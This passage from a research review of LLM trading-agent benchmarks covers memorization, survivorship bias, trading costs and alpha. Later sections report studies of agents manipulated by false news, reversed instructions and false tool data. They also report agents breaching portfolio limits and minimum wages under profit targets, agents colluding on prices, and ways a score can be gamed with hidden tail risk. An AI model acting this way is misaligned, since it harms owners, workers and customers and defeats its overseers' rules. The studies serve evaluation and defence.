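Checking the prompts can't reveal what a model learned in training. Wang therefore asked models, without giving them any data, how individual stocks had moved over 20-day windows in 2022. GPT-5.6 Luna's guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, and it named the right direction 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. For windows after its training cutoff, the correlation fell to 0.25, with an interval that includes zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had also memorized much of 2022 (0.52), while Llama 3.2 3B had memorized almost none of it (0.06).

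This memory did not clearly improve trading. In 43 pairs of runs that differed only in whether names and dates were visible, the named run returned 1.3 percentage points more on average, but it also had more market exposure. When GPT-5.6 Luna forecast the next 20 days from the same data with and without names, the names did not improve its forecasts. Wang concludes that the model does not use its memory in this task. But the blind runs may have hidden too little. In 2020, SPY lost a third of its value in 23 trading days, and a model might recognize that fall without any dates. Memory would then help both versions, so comparing them wouldn't show its effect.

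*From Knowing to Doing* found a clearer effect on what an agent writes. Its benchmark, KTD-FIN, covers the large Chinese stocks in the CSI300 index and gives the agent only prices, trading volumes and figures derived from them. Any statement about a company's business must therefore come from the model's memory. With real names visible, the model Step-3.5-Flash bought Kweichow Moutai as a "liquor leader". It also cited a price jump on October 18, which it could not have found in the data, as a reason to buy the chipmaker SMIC. With names and dates hidden, the same model wrote only about returns, volatility and rankings. Given only a list of stocks, it traded when the list showed real names and kept its cash when the list showed codes.

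The agent did no better when it was given company names, although its rationales then read more like an analyst's work and a text grader could well prefer them. With research tools available, its median return was -2.1% with names and dates and -1.8% without. In another version, which hid the names and kept the dates, the model wrote that one stock's "fundamental support remains strong", although it had no financial accounts and did not know which company it was.

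The reference to October 18 in the rationales is direct evidence that the model had memorized information about the period, which the return alone could not have shown.

The researchers also tested how well the codes concealed the stocks by asking ten strong models to identify the stock and the date from the masked data. The best model had the right stock among its five guesses in 10.2% of cases, and no model got both the stock and the approximate date right in more than 1.5% of cases. But masking also removes knowledge that an investor could legitimately have used at the time, such as what a company makes.

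The main alternative is to test only on dates after the training cutoff. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report in *Profit Mirage* that impressive backtest returns disappear after that point. Memorization would produce this pattern, but Xu and colleagues caution that the later period is also a different market, so a fall in returns does not by itself prove that memorization caused the earlier gains.

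### Stocks chosen with hindsight

The 56 companies in rta-bench-1 are today's largest, a list nobody could have drawn up in January 2020. The test therefore has survivorship bias, because it leaves out companies that failed or shrank. An equal-weighted portfolio of the 56 gained 40.1% in 2020, 22.9 percentage points more than SPY, without any agent making a choice. Wang found that a simple trend-following rule gained 67.4% that year, more than any agent, but it chose from the same favourable list.

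Hindsight in the list also distorts the scores of single decisions. Over the 20 trading days after a trade, the stocks that Wang's agents had bought beat SPY by 1.01% on average, and the stocks they had sold beat it by 0.94%. The t-statistic for the bought stocks was 2.8, which would normally be good evidence of skill. But stocks on this list tended to beat SPY whatever the agents did with them, so at most the difference of 0.07 percentage points could reflect good choices. Five days after a sale, the sold stocks were ahead by 0.32%. Wang takes this as a sign that the agents sell too early, but the composition of the list may explain part of it.

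In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Cucuringu and colleagues (2025) tested how much published results depend on the choice of stocks and dates. They first reran FinMem, an agent that stores past events in a layered memory, on four famous stocks over the six months of 2022 and 2023 that its developers had reported. The table gives the annual Sharpe ratios.

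| Stock | FinMem as reported | Rerun with GPT-4o-mini | Rerun with GPT-4o | Buy and hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 2.68 | 0.93 | 0.40 | -0.34 |
| Netflix | 2.02 | 1.70 | 0.90 | 1.33 |
| Amazon | 0.23 | 0.30 | -0.97 | -0.46 |
| Microsoft | 1.44 | -0.55 | 0.79 | 0.97 |

The rerun does not prove that the reported figures were wrong, because the researchers had to guess the trading costs and risk-free rate, which earlier studies had left out. The smaller GPT-4o-mini also beat GPT-4o on three of the four stocks, which suggests that much of the variation is luck. Still, the Tesla result of 2.68 alone would have given a very flattering picture of the agent.

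Li and colleagues then built FINSABER, a test that covers two decades and more than 100 stocks. It uses the stocks listed at each point in time, including those that were later delisted. On this test, the reported advantages of LLM agents shrank markedly. The agents invested too cautiously in rising markets and too aggressively in falling ones. The models had probably read about most of those years in training, but that should have helped them if it had any effect, so it is unlikely to explain their poor results.

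### Costs that the backtest leaves out

A strategy can use real information about future prices and still earn nothing after trading costs. Wang had GPT-5.6 Luna rate the tone of each day's headlines and found that the ratings slightly predicted the next day's returns, even with correct publication times. But 82% of the top-ranked stocks changed every day. At that turnover, a cost of 2.7 basis points on every purchase and sale would have erased the gain, and rta-bench-1 charges at least 5.

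Xu and colleagues cite a test of TradingAgents, a system in which several LLMs take roles such as analyst, trader and risk manager. On five stocks over one year, its Sharpe ratio was 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after. They note that readers can't reconstruct either ratio from the published figures.

Running the model costs money, which lowers the percentage return of a small account more than that of a large one. At a hypothetical $1 per trading day, the model would cost a $10,000 account about 2.5% a year and a $1 million account about 0.025%.

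### Market exposure and alpha

For an agent that holds stocks, the market's own rise or fall often explains much of the return. Wang's four-factor regression separates it from the agent's choices by fitting this equation to the daily returns of each run:

excess return = alpha + b₁ × market + b₂ × size + b₃ × growth + b₄ × momentum + error

The daily returns of the four factors are known. The regression finds the values of alpha and the four exposures (b₁ to b₄) that minimize the sum of squared errors.

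An agent that kept half its money in SPY and half in Treasury bills throughout 2022 would have lost about 9.3%, minus the interest on its bills, because SPY lost 18.6%. It would have beaten the market by about 9 percentage points without any skill at choosing investments. The regression would assign it a market exposure of 0.5 and an alpha of zero.

All six models in rta-bench-1 lost less than SPY in 2022, largely because they held 44% of their money in stocks on an average day. Claude Haiku 5.5 even gained 1.4% in its blind run, with a market exposure of 0.01, so its return had almost no connection with the market.

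None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. In the median run, exposures accounted for 78% of the return. Wang calculates this share from the absolute sizes of the return's parts, so it is not a share of the profit. For example, if exposures contributed +6 and -1 percentage points and alpha contributed -2, the sizes would sum to 9, and exposures would account for 7 of that, or 78%.

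The lack of significant alphas is weak evidence about any single run. The standard error of alpha was about 7.2% a year, so a run would need a measured alpha of about 14% to pass the usual threshold for significance. An agent with a true alpha of 5%, which would be excellent for a fund manager, would pass only about one time in ten.

Averaging over runs gives a stronger test. The mean alpha was -2.3% a year, with an interval from -4.7% to 0.1%, which excludes a substantial average advantage. The true uncertainty may be larger, because Wang computed the interval from 18 combinations of model and period that share only three markets.

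Alpha, too, reflects more than stock picking. The regression assumes constant exposures within each period, but the agents changed theirs a lot. In 2020 they held 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak on February 19, 14% at its low on March 23, and only 42% at the end of June. A constant exposure cannot capture the cost of selling low and buying back late, so some of that cost ends up in alpha.

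Changes in market exposure can also make a new prompt look like an improvement. In a pilot study, Wang added four risk rules to the prompt, including one to hold at least 30% cash in uncertain markets. Returns rose by 7.3 percentage points on average and improved in 8 of 9 pairs of runs. In a follow-up with one model, the same rules lowered returns by an average of 7.5 points. Neither average was statistically distinguishable from zero. In the follow-up, the rules raised returns by 12.6 points in the falling market of 2022, so a test on that year alone would have made them look like an improvement. They lowered returns by 25.5 points in 2020, when the agent missed much of the rebound. A plain instruction to keep 30% of the money in cash had a similar effect, raising returns by 11.9 points in 2022 and lowering them by 21.4 in 2020.

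### Random picks and missing headlines

To judge the picks separately from market exposure, Wang replaced the stock in each decision with a random one from the same sector, kept the day and direction of the trade, and repeated this 1,000 times. A run without skill should on average land at the 50th percentile of these random versions, and the agents' runs averaged the 54th. Seven of the 91 runs were above the 95th percentile and six were below the 5th. Chance alone would put four or five at each end.

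The same exercise with whole portfolios gave an average of 48. This comparison also removes most of the benefit of hindsight, because the replacement stocks came from the same list of 56.

Wang then tested what the headlines contributed by having GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash trade all three periods again, once with no headlines and once with other companies' headlines. Without headlines, returns were 0.3 percentage points lower on average, with an interval from 3.4 points lower to 2.7 points higher. With the wrong headlines, they were 2.2 points lower, with an interval from 5.3 points lower to 1.1 points higher. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero, but a real loss of a few points would also fit these results.

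In the runs with correct headlines, the agents gave news as the reason for 29% of their decisions. They favoured stocks with good news about earnings or the company's outlook. Such news moves prices, so a text grader would have had little to object to, but most of the move was over by the next open. Someone who reads only the rationale can see that an agent picked relevant news, but can't tell whether the price already reflects it.

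### Ten larger models on Chinese stocks

Wang's results might differ for more capable models. *From Knowing to Doing* tested ten such models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with names and dates hidden. The CSI300 index gained 36.9% between January 2024 and April 2026, and five of the ten agents beat it.

KTD-FIN instead separates exposure from selection for each trading day. It runs a regression across all the stocks to estimate what each of nine characteristics, such as volatility or recent momentum, earned that day. It then uses the agent's holdings at the time to calculate how much of its return came from the market, from these characteristics, and from the particular stocks. Because the exposures can change daily, this method handles moves in and out of the market better than a single regression over the whole period.

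| Agent | Total return | From market and styles | From stock selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +85.3% | +71.0 | -0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | +61.3% | +51.8 | -14.9 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | +61.0% | +58.0 | -4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +58.8% | +51.6 | +0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | -24.2% | +54.1 | -77.8 |

Stock selection lowered the returns of nine of the ten agents and contributed practically nothing for the tenth, Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 ranked second by total return but sixth by stock selection.

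The parts of the decomposition do not add up to the total return. For GPT-5.5, they sum to 36.9% instead of 61.3%. The decomposition averages several runs, whereas the leaderboard gives the median run, which may explain some of the gap. The decomposition also has no margins of error, so readers can't tell whether -0.7 differs from +0.2, or either from zero. These problems are less likely to explain the poor results at the bottom, where four agents lost between 38 and 78 points through selection. Those four also traded the most.

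SFM, a conventional machine-learning model trained on earlier prices, gained 86.6% with a maximum drawdown (the largest fall from a peak) of 7.4%. Qwen3.6-Plus gained about the same, but its maximum drawdown was 24.5%.

### How often published studies control for these problems

Zhang (2026), in *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, examined 91 papers on LLM trading. Zhang committed to the list of papers, the coding rules and five hypotheses before the coding began. Language models did the coding and had to support each answer with a quotation, which a script then looked up in the paper. Of the 91 papers, 75 contain a trading test:

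- 38 of them deduct no trading costs, 30 deduct a flat rate, and 7 estimate costs from market data.
- The median test lasts 12 months, and about a quarter last six months or less.
- In 51 papers, the test period may overlap with the model's training data. All but one of these lack an adequate control, such as a live test or a model trained only on text from before the test.
- Only 5 papers combine trading costs, a control for leaked information, and a count of the strategies or configurations tried.

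Thirty papers reported a number of trials or adjusted their result for it, four times the share Zhang had predicted. But 23 of them only gave a number, and in 13 of those it was a count of repeated runs of one configuration, which measures the agent's randomness rather than the size of the search.

Zhang also expected papers that used short tests or left out trading costs to report higher Sharpe ratios. Only 13 papers stated a usable ratio in the abstract or conclusion, too few to test this. Their median ratio was 2.0, which would have a 95% interval from about 0 to 4 if measured over one year. Zhang sells research tools in this field and chose the collection of papers, but has published the codes and quotations so that others can check them.

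Xu and colleagues read fewer studies in more depth, checking whether each of 18 documented six things: when information became available, what the model could remember, how the assets were chosen, what trading cost, how the final configuration was selected, and how results differed between market periods. No study fully met any of the first five criteria where they applied. Of the 16 studies where model memory was relevant, 11 disclosed nothing about it. For market periods, the review lists four studies as adequate in its text but six in its table.

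In several of their examples, a control for one problem takes the place of a control for another. FinMem repeated its trials five times, which is good practice, but it also chose the agent's attitude to risk based on the agent's return in the test period. FinCon, a system of several cooperating agents, admitted a stock to its portfolio pool only if the stock had more than 800 news articles across the training and test periods, so a company had to remain newsworthy to qualify. CryptoTrade justifies its choice of cryptocurrencies with market values from June 2024, although some of its test periods fall in 2023.

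Both audits measure what researchers reported. A missing control leaves a return unexplained, but it does not show whether the return was inflated or by how much.

*The Alpha Illusion* (Ye, Han and colleagues, 2026) draws a stronger conclusion: reported alpha from LLM agents should not count as evidence that they are ready for real money. Its central argument, which harbourfrontquant quotes in *How Effective Are LLM Trading Agents?*, is that public results are not yet enough to distinguish predictive ability from leaked information, missing costs and luck in short samples. The paper adds three problems that would remain even after a perfect evaluation: a model's expressed confidence is not a probability someone can trade on, skill at telling a story is not skill at carrying out numerical decisions, and a model's habits can create undisclosed exposures.

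KTD-FIN supports the last point, since its LLM agents shared a preference for volatile stocks that had recently moved. The first two points are reasons to expect poor results but don't discredit good ones. If an agent earned a significant alpha after costs over several years of clean testing, its unreliable stated confidence would hardly matter. Ye and colleagues recommend using LLMs to extract information from text and leaving forecasts, position sizes and orders to separate programs, which would also make each part easier to test.

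### Live tests and their limits

A live test rules out information from the future, including anything in the model's memory, and the organizers must choose the assets before they know which will do well. But a rising market raises returns in a live account as much as in a simulated one, and a developer can still run ten agents and publish only the best result. Costs are also a problem, because *LiveTradeBench* leaves out fees and so, according to Xu and colleagues, does DeepFund, another live benchmark.

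Zhang and colleagues, who built AlphaForgeBench, object that a live result depends on the weeks when the agent ran, so nobody can replicate it. A model released in March can't enter a contest that ended in December. If it trades in April instead, any difference between its result and the contest results could come from the market as well as the model. Running more accounts doesn't solve this. The token fleet of Barton and colleagues called its model 7.5 million times, but all of those calls fell within the same 21 days in one market.

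AlphaForgeBench's method of having models write strategies as code is repeatable, but it uses past prices, so the memory problem returns. The test uses seven assets from the cryptocurrency and US stock markets, and a model that remembers how such assets behaved may write rules that suit them.

| Test | Can later information reach the agent? | Can a new model take the same test? |
|---|---|---|
| Backtest with real names | Yes, through the prompt or the model's memory | Yes |
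| Backtest with masked names and dates | Yes, but less easily through memory | Yes |
| Backtest after the training cutoff | Only through the prompt | Only if its cutoff is early enough |
| Live test | No | No |

An evaluator can combine the last two approaches. If the organizers of a live test store all prices and headlines with their exact publication times, later models can replay the same days, provided their training data end before the test begins. Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose training data end in January 2025, can be tested this way on the 2026 period of rta-bench-1. For Claude Haiku 5.5, with a cutoff in June 2026, only the last few months of that period are usable. Such an archive grows as new days are added, but models with later cutoffs can use less of its early part. The usable part is therefore likely to stay far shorter than the nearly eight years needed to test an agent with a true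 Sharpe ratio of 1.

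## Gaming the score, deceptive markets and profitable rule-breaking

Even with clean data and correct accounting, a score can be unreliable if someone stands to gain from a misleading result. An agent can raise its score with a strategy that earns nothing on average. Other people can plant false information that changes the agent's trades. An agent can also make a real profit by breaking rules that the score ignores.

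### A steady gain with a hidden loss

Suppose a strategy gains 1% more than Treasury bills in 98 months out of 100 and loses 49% in the other two. Its expected excess return is 0.98 × 1 - 0.02 × 49 = 0, so it requires no skill. An investor who held it for many years would typically lose about 4% a year, because it takes 68 good months to recover from one loss of 49%, and such a loss occurs every 50 months on average.

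The chance of getting through two years without such a loss is 0.98²⁴, or 62%. Suppose ordinary market noise has a monthly standard deviation of 0.5%. A record without a crash then shows an average monthly excess return of 1% and a Sharpe ratio of 2 a month, or about 7 a year, even though the true ratio is zero.

The usual tests of significance make this worse. By Lo's formula, the standard error of the annual ratio is about 1.2, so the record is nearly six standard errors above zero. The minimum track record length is three months. Corrections for skewness don't help, because the strategy's true skewness of -6.9 comes entirely from the crashes, and the record contains no crashes.

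One way to get such returns is to sell put options, which insure the buyer against a fall in share prices. The seller collects a small premium in most months and pays out heavily in a crash. *Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk* (Maillard, 2017) states more generally that manipulation usually involves risks that the variance of returns does not reflect.

An agent can also do this without options. Suppose it sells each position after a 1% gain or a 49% loss, whichever comes first. A price with no trend that starts at 100 has a 49/50, or 98%, probability of reaching 101 before 51. A benchmark that counts only completed trades would give this agent a 98% win rate. One that revalues open positions every day would show losses as they build up, but would give no warning before the price falls.

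This can happen without anyone intending it. If a developer tests a hundred versions of an agent on two years of prices and keeps the one with the best Sharpe ratio, a version that takes hidden risks has a 62% chance of appearing to perform very well. Training that rewards an agent for its ratio over short periods would also favour hidden risk-taking, since most of those periods contain no crash.

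### How an unskilled manager can copy a skilled record

Foster and Young (2007), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, worked out how far a fund manager with no skill can game the score. Suppose the manager has $100 and wants to show a return 10% above the benchmark.

1. The manager sells 110 options, each of which pays the buyer $1 if a share index falls below a certain level by the end of the day. The level is such that each option sells for about 9.1 cents.
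2. The sale brings in $10, so the fund now holds $110.
3. If the index stays above the level, the options expire worthless and the fund has gained 10%. The manager holds the benchmark for the rest of the year.
4. If the index falls below the level, the buyers collect $110 and the fund is empty.

The option's price sets an upper limit on the probability of the disaster. Under standard assumptions about option pricing, an option that pays $1 and sells for 9.1 cents pays out at most 9.1% of the time, so the fund has at least a 90.9% chance of surviving, or 1/1.10.

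In general, an unskilled manager can reproduce any series of positive excess returns with a probability of at least 1 divided by the total growth they produce. Returns of 10% a year for ten years multiply the money by 2.59, so the chance of faking that record is at least 39%. For 1% a month over two years, it is at least 79%. The unskilled manager doesn't need to know how a skilled manager earns the returns.

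This limits how much a track record can prove. Suppose that 10% of managers can beat the benchmark by 10% every year and the rest are imitators. After ten years, all of the skilled managers and 39% of the imitators are still in business with perfect records. Only about 22% of these survivors are skilled, although all of them have very high Sharpe ratios.

Foster and Young mainly studied fees. They show that if a contract never charges managers for poor performance, an imitator earns at least as much, per dollar of expected returns, as the manager being imitated. Delaying bonuses, paying them only when the fund reaches a new peak, or making managers invest their own money does not separate imitators from the managers they imitate. The published version, *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (2010), adds that imitators can still capture a sizable share of the fees when investors can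 reclaim bonuses or impose penalties.

A leaderboard works like this kind of contract. The winner gets publicity and customers, while a developer whose agent finishes last loses little because they can enter a new agent in the next contest.

The proof requires a market in suitable options, but most of the trading agents in published tests can hold only shares, tokens or futures. Anyone who looks at the account can also easily discover the strategy, because the sold options are there before any loss occurs. Foster and Young concede that the strategy might not fool an auditor in its plain form, although a manager could disguise it. They conclude that investors will find it extremely difficult to identify skill from returns alone, but that specific knowledge of the strategy can help.

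### A measure that resists manipulation

In *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*, Goetzmann, Ingersoll, Spiegel and Welch (2007) found that managers can substantially inflate popular performance measures, even when trading is expensive. They also described a measure that managers cannot inflate in this way.

Rácz (2019), in *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data*, explains several ways to game the Sharpe ratio. One is to stop after a lucky start. If a fund makes a gain in January and holds Treasury bills for the rest of the year, its annual Sharpe ratio is exactly 1, whether the gain was 1% or 20%, because a larger gain raises the average and the standard deviation in the same proportion. An agent that receives its Sharpe ratio with every prompt, as in Nof1's first contest, has the information it needs to do this.

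The manipulation-proof measure is

Θ = 1 / ((1 - ρ) × Δt) × ln[(1/T) × Σ ((1 + rₜ) / (1 + fₜ))^(1 - ρ)]

Here rₜ is the portfolio's return in period t, fₜ is the riskless return, T is the number of periods, and Δt is the length of a period in years. The number ρ sets how strongly the investor dislikes risk, and researchers usually choose a value between 2 and 4. The result is the guaranteed yearly return above Treasury bills that an investor with that dislike of risk would find as attractive as the portfolio's actual returns.

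Each part of the formula prevents a kind of manipulation. With ρ = 3, it raises every month's growth factor to the power -2, so a month that halves the portfolio adds 4 to the sum, while a flat month adds 1. Large losses therefore count for far more than they would in a simple average. The formula also adds up the months separately, so a quiet month can't improve the score of an earlier lucky one. The fund that stopped after January scores about 1% if it gained 1% and 4.7% if it gained 5%.

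The table applies both measures to the strategy with the hidden loss.

| Record | Annual Sharpe ratio | Manipulation-proof measure (ρ = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Two years without a crash | 6.9 | +11.9% |
| Two years with one crash | -0.4 | -57% |
| The true odds (2% chance of a crash each month) | 0 | -22% |

On the true odds, the measure scores the strategy much lower than the Sharpe ratio does, which rates it as merely worthless. But on the crash-free record, the measure gives it +11.9%, almost the full return. The measure weighs losses correctly once they are in the data but cannot account for losses that have not happened yet, which is the main problem in a short test.

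The score also depends on ρ. On the true odds, it is -11% with ρ = 2 and -39% with ρ = 4, so benchmark designers should fix ρ before they see the results.

Under the formula, managers can raise the measure by smoothing their reported returns (spreading a loss over several months), although Rácz states that they can't. A month of +4% and a month of -2% score 10.4% a year, while two months of +1% score 11.9%. The advantage is much smaller than with the Sharpe ratio, which becomes infinite when returns never vary. Smoothing is also hard for agents that trade listed shares, because anyone can look up the prices.

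The doubt ratio, a companion statistic that Brown and colleagues proposed in 2010, does better on the crash-free record. It is roughly twice the average excess return divided by its variance, plus 1. A very high value means that the returns are suspiciously good for their apparent risk. According to Rácz, Brown and colleagues found values above 150 in 34 hedge funds, 2% of their sample, and other statistical tests also flagged 27 of the 34. The crash-free record has a doubt ratio of about 800.

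But an agent with slightly noisier returns could escape detection. With monthly noise of 1.2% instead of 0.5%, the doubt ratio falls below 150 while the annual Sharpe ratio is still almost 3. An agent that really earns small, steady profits would also look suspicious. The doubt ratio can therefore help decide when to inspect an agent's positions, but it cannot replace the inspection.

### False news, false prices and false records

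Other people can also manipulate an agent's results. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) replayed October's prices for about 100 large American technology and growth stocks to two kinds of agents. Adaptive agents decide which tools to use and when, while procedural agents go through fixed stages of analysis, decision and order. Each agent started with $5,000 and paid no trading costs. The researchers interfered with one part of the system at a time.

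| Adaptive agent | Return | Annual Sharpe ratio | Largest single position |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interference | 7.8% | 5.7 | 39% |
| With genuine news added | 11.6% | 4.3 | 80% |
| With false news instead | 5.3% | 3.2 | 77% |
| Instructions reversed | 0.9% | 0.3 | 100% |
| Invented trades in its records | 1.9% | 1.6 | 43% |
| One of its holdings hidden from it | 9.8% | 5.3 | 63% |

False news cut the return by more than half compared with genuine news. Reversed instructions hurt the return more, and the agent made 391 trades instead of 47. These effects on returns are uncertain because the test covers a single month, over which an annualized Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 3.5, and the tables give no results from repeated runs. The eightfold increase in trades is stronger evidence that the reversed instructions affected the agent than the difference in Sharpe ratios is.

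In the last row, interference raised the return. The agent's records always showed that it owned none of one stock, so it kept buying more. The stock went up, so the agent profited from the error. An evaluator who saw only the return would have preferred the deceived agent to the sound one.

The same kind of interference caused the procedural agent to lose 61% of its money. Its records always showed that it still held a stock, so it kept selling it, including shares it did not own, and built up a huge bet that its price would fall. Even so, the agent's Sharpe ratio was 1.98, compared with 2.89 without interference.

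The Sharpe ratio can be positive despite a loss of 61% because it uses the simple average of returns. If an account falls by 80% and then triples, its average return is (-80 + 200) / 2 = +60%, but it has lost 40% of its money. The gap is this large because the returns are so volatile, and it would be negligible for a calm portfolio. Anyone who ranks agents by the Sharpe ratio should therefore also check how much money each agent had left.

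Yan and colleagues consider the procedural agent fairly robust to false news because it returned 5.8%, which they describe as close to its return without interference. But in their other tables, the agent returned only 0.9% to 1.0% without interference. Either the baselines differ or the false news made the agent more profitable, and neither would show that it is robust.

In another experiment, the agent's price tool returned false prices. It first showed Microsoft and Apple shares at about 60% below their real price, and the agent bought. A day later it showed a full recovery, and the agent sold everything. On the third day the agent acted as if it still held the Apple shares, and its estimate of the portfolio's value diverged from the true value. An evaluator must calculate the score from an independent source of prices and trades, because any figure that passes through the agent's tools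 may be false.

### How often false news changes a decision

*Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) studies an attacker with much less access, who can only post text in public and hope the agent's news feed picks it up. The main agent runs on GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, and trades 15 American stocks. An attack counted as successful if the agent's order differed from the one it gave without the false item. As a control, the researchers repeated the decisions 150 times without false news, and none changed.

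False information changed the agent's decision in 62% of trials. Text that tried to override its instructions succeeded in only 14%, or 16% excluding a type of attack that could not have worked on this agent. The usual concern in LLM security is that override attempts are the greater threat. But an agent with a clear trading policy mostly ignores outside commands, while acting on news is part of that policy.

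Stronger models were only partly protected. On the five attacks in this comparison, false information changed 65% of decisions by GPT-4o-mini, 44% by GPT-4o and 45% by GPT-5. A security test that labels its attacks can make a vulnerable model look immune. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored every false item that the researchers marked as adversarial, but it changed 46% of its decisions when the same items appeared as ordinary headlines.

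How the system combines its models can matter more than which model it uses. In a smaller test on eight stocks, a single agent changed 75% of its decisions. When three analyst models read the same news and a fourth combined their views before the trader decided, the figure fell to 9%. When the analysts debated instead, it was 74%. The researchers checked whether the system with the fourth model was simply less inclined to trade and found no large difference, although eight stocks are too few to rule out a small one.

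These success rates reflect a failure to check the source rather than bad judgment. If a company's chief executive really had been arrested, selling the shares would be reasonable. An agent that ignores all news would get a perfect security score, but a useful defence has to block false reports without blocking true ones. Wang and Saxena therefore recommend reporting how often a defence blocks true reports.

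They also calculated how the attacks changed returns in a two-month backtest on six stocks, with $10,000 of the agent's own money and $10,000 borrowed. Repeated false good news left the agent $1,309 better off on average than without the attack. Most of that came from one stock that rose sharply, and the median gain was $746. The average maximum drawdown grew by 7.9 percentage points. Repeated false bad news cost the agent $309 on average, because it stayed out of stocks that went up.

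In both cases the attacker chose the direction of the trades, and the market then determined whether they made money. The return is a poor alarm for this reason. To find out whether an agent can be deceived, an evaluator has to compare its decisions with and without the false information. (In TraderBench, where the false signals were in the prices, three of the five active models scored about the same with them as without, and GPT-4o scored higher.)

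### Other traders, larger accounts and copies of the same agent

A trader's score depends on what other traders do, even if none of them is hostile. In perpetual futures, every dollar one side gains comes from the other, and the exchange charges both sides fees. An agent that profits against careless opponents may lose against better ones without having changed, so its score measures how well it did against a particular group of traders.

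The size of the account matters because buying pushes the price up. Suppose a strategy finds shares that are about to rise by 0.5%, and every $100,000 of purchases raises the price by 0.1% before the order is complete. (These figures are invented, and the example ignores the cost of selling.)

| Total purchases | Price increase from buying | Return left | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.01% | 0.49% | $49 |
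| $100,000 | 0.10% | 0.40% | $400 |
| $250,000 | 0.25% | 0.25% | $625 |
| $500,000 | 0.50% | 0% | $0 |

The smallest account has the best percentage return, and therefore usually the best Sharpe ratio, while dollar profit peaks at $250,000. A score from a $10,000 account is weak evidence of how the same agent would do with $10 million.

This arithmetic is the same whether one agent invests $500,000 or fifty agents invest $10,000 each. If a published test makes an agent popular, the agent's users will compete for the same shares and may use up the profit that the test measured. A backtest can't show this effect by itself, because past prices don't respond to new orders.

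Copies of an agent also tend to act at the same moment. Nearly half the active accounts in Barton and colleagues' token fleet once bought the same token within an hour, without any attack. Wang and Saxena point out that a single false report could make every agent that reads the same feed act at once. In their backtest, each false item led an agent to trade about $16,000, so a thousand such agents would trade $16 million in the same direction. They roughly estimate that the resulting price change would cost each agent $5 to $20 in a thinly traded stock, but they do not know how many agents share a feed.

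### When a profit target conflicts with a rule

Even when a score reflects real profit, the agent may have earned it in a way its owner would never permit. Ling, Han and Wang (2026) test this in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* with EconSafeBench, a set of 828 cases in which an agent has an economic goal and a rule that obstructs it.

The agents manage portfolios, quote prices as market makers, give financial advice, set wages, and run an online platform. They can break the rules by breaching a numerical limit, deceiving someone, discriminating, or using private data without permission. The agents act through tools, such as one that sets an employee's wage, and in most cases a program compares the figure the agent entered with the legal limit. An LLM judge grades only three types of violation, which depend on wording. It agreed with human graders on 89% of 92 sampled decisions.

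Each case has up to three versions. In one, the agent has only its goal, in another, the user asks it to break the rule, and in a third, someone else, such as a manager or a client, pressures it.

All eight models broke rules: GLM-5 in 8.5% of its actions, GPT-5.4 in 10.7%, Qwen2.5-7B in 40.6%, and the other five in between 24% and 29%. Even when no one asked for a violation, the rates ranged from 10% to 30%.

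In the test most relevant to trading, a fund limited how much the agent could put into a single risky asset. No model exceeded the limit when the user openly asked it to. When given only a return target, Qwen2.5-7B exceeded the limit in 94% of cases, GPT-5.4-mini in 92%, o3-mini in 55%, DeepSeek-V3.2 in 31%, and GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 in 2%. A safety test consisting only of improper requests would have missed these violations in every model.

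The pattern did not hold for minimum wages, which the models violated in 0% to 25% of cases under a cost target alone and in 44% to 100% when the user requested it. Across the whole benchmark, six of the eight models broke more rules on request than on their own.

The cases without outside pressure are also not as free of it as the label suggests. In the example that Ling and colleagues print, a company wants to hire 20 people in a city with a minimum wage of 2,320 yuan a month. The prompt contains a draft plan to pay 2,180 yuan at first, and it mentions that an executive has warned against raising starting pay too far. An agent that approves this plan has followed a suggestion, though nobody told it to break the law. (Qwen2.5-7B, the worst model overall, raised the wage to 2,320 in this case.)

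### Thirty periods with a rising target

Ling and colleagues also let the agents work for 30 periods with a memory of earlier ones. The target became more demanding after every ten periods, except in a control group, where it stayed the same.

In the control group, no portfolio agent exceeded its limit. In the group with rising targets, all eight models complied during the first ten periods. After the first increase, no permitted trade could reach the target, and the average violation rate jumped to 88%. It was 84% in the last ten periods. GPT-5.4, which had almost never exceeded the limit in single decisions, did so every time after the first increase.

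The models differed more clearly in the wage experiment. In the last ten periods, the target was 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-5 never paid less than the minimum, while the other five models paid less in 47% to 100% of their decisions.

The comparison with the control group is good evidence that the targets caused the violations. The experiment was harsher than many real situations, because an agent could meet the later targets only by breaking the rule. But investors and managers also set impossible targets, often without knowing it. For example, a return target of 20% a year looks equally harmless in a prompt whether or not it is achievable.

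The violation rates exclude cases in which an agent took no action, which can make an agent look worse or better than it is. When users asked GLM-5 to pay less than the minimum wage, it did nothing in 71% of cases. Its violation rate of 57% covers only the other 29%. If inaction counts as complying with the law, the rate is 17%.

### Collusion and inside information

Competing sellers can raise their profits by all keeping prices high. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), LLM agents set prices in simulated markets with few sellers. They quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Small, seemingly harmless changes to the wording of the prompt had a large effect on how high prices went. The study attributes the high prices partly to concern about starting a price war.

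A profit score doesn't show whether the profit came from this or from good business. Suppose two shops buy an item for $6. If both charge $8, each sells 50 and earns $100. If both charge $10, each sells 40 and earns $160. The agents that keep prices high score 60% better, and the score leaves out the extra amount customers pay. The outcome is also hard to judge from one agent's behaviour, since any shop is allowed to charge $10.

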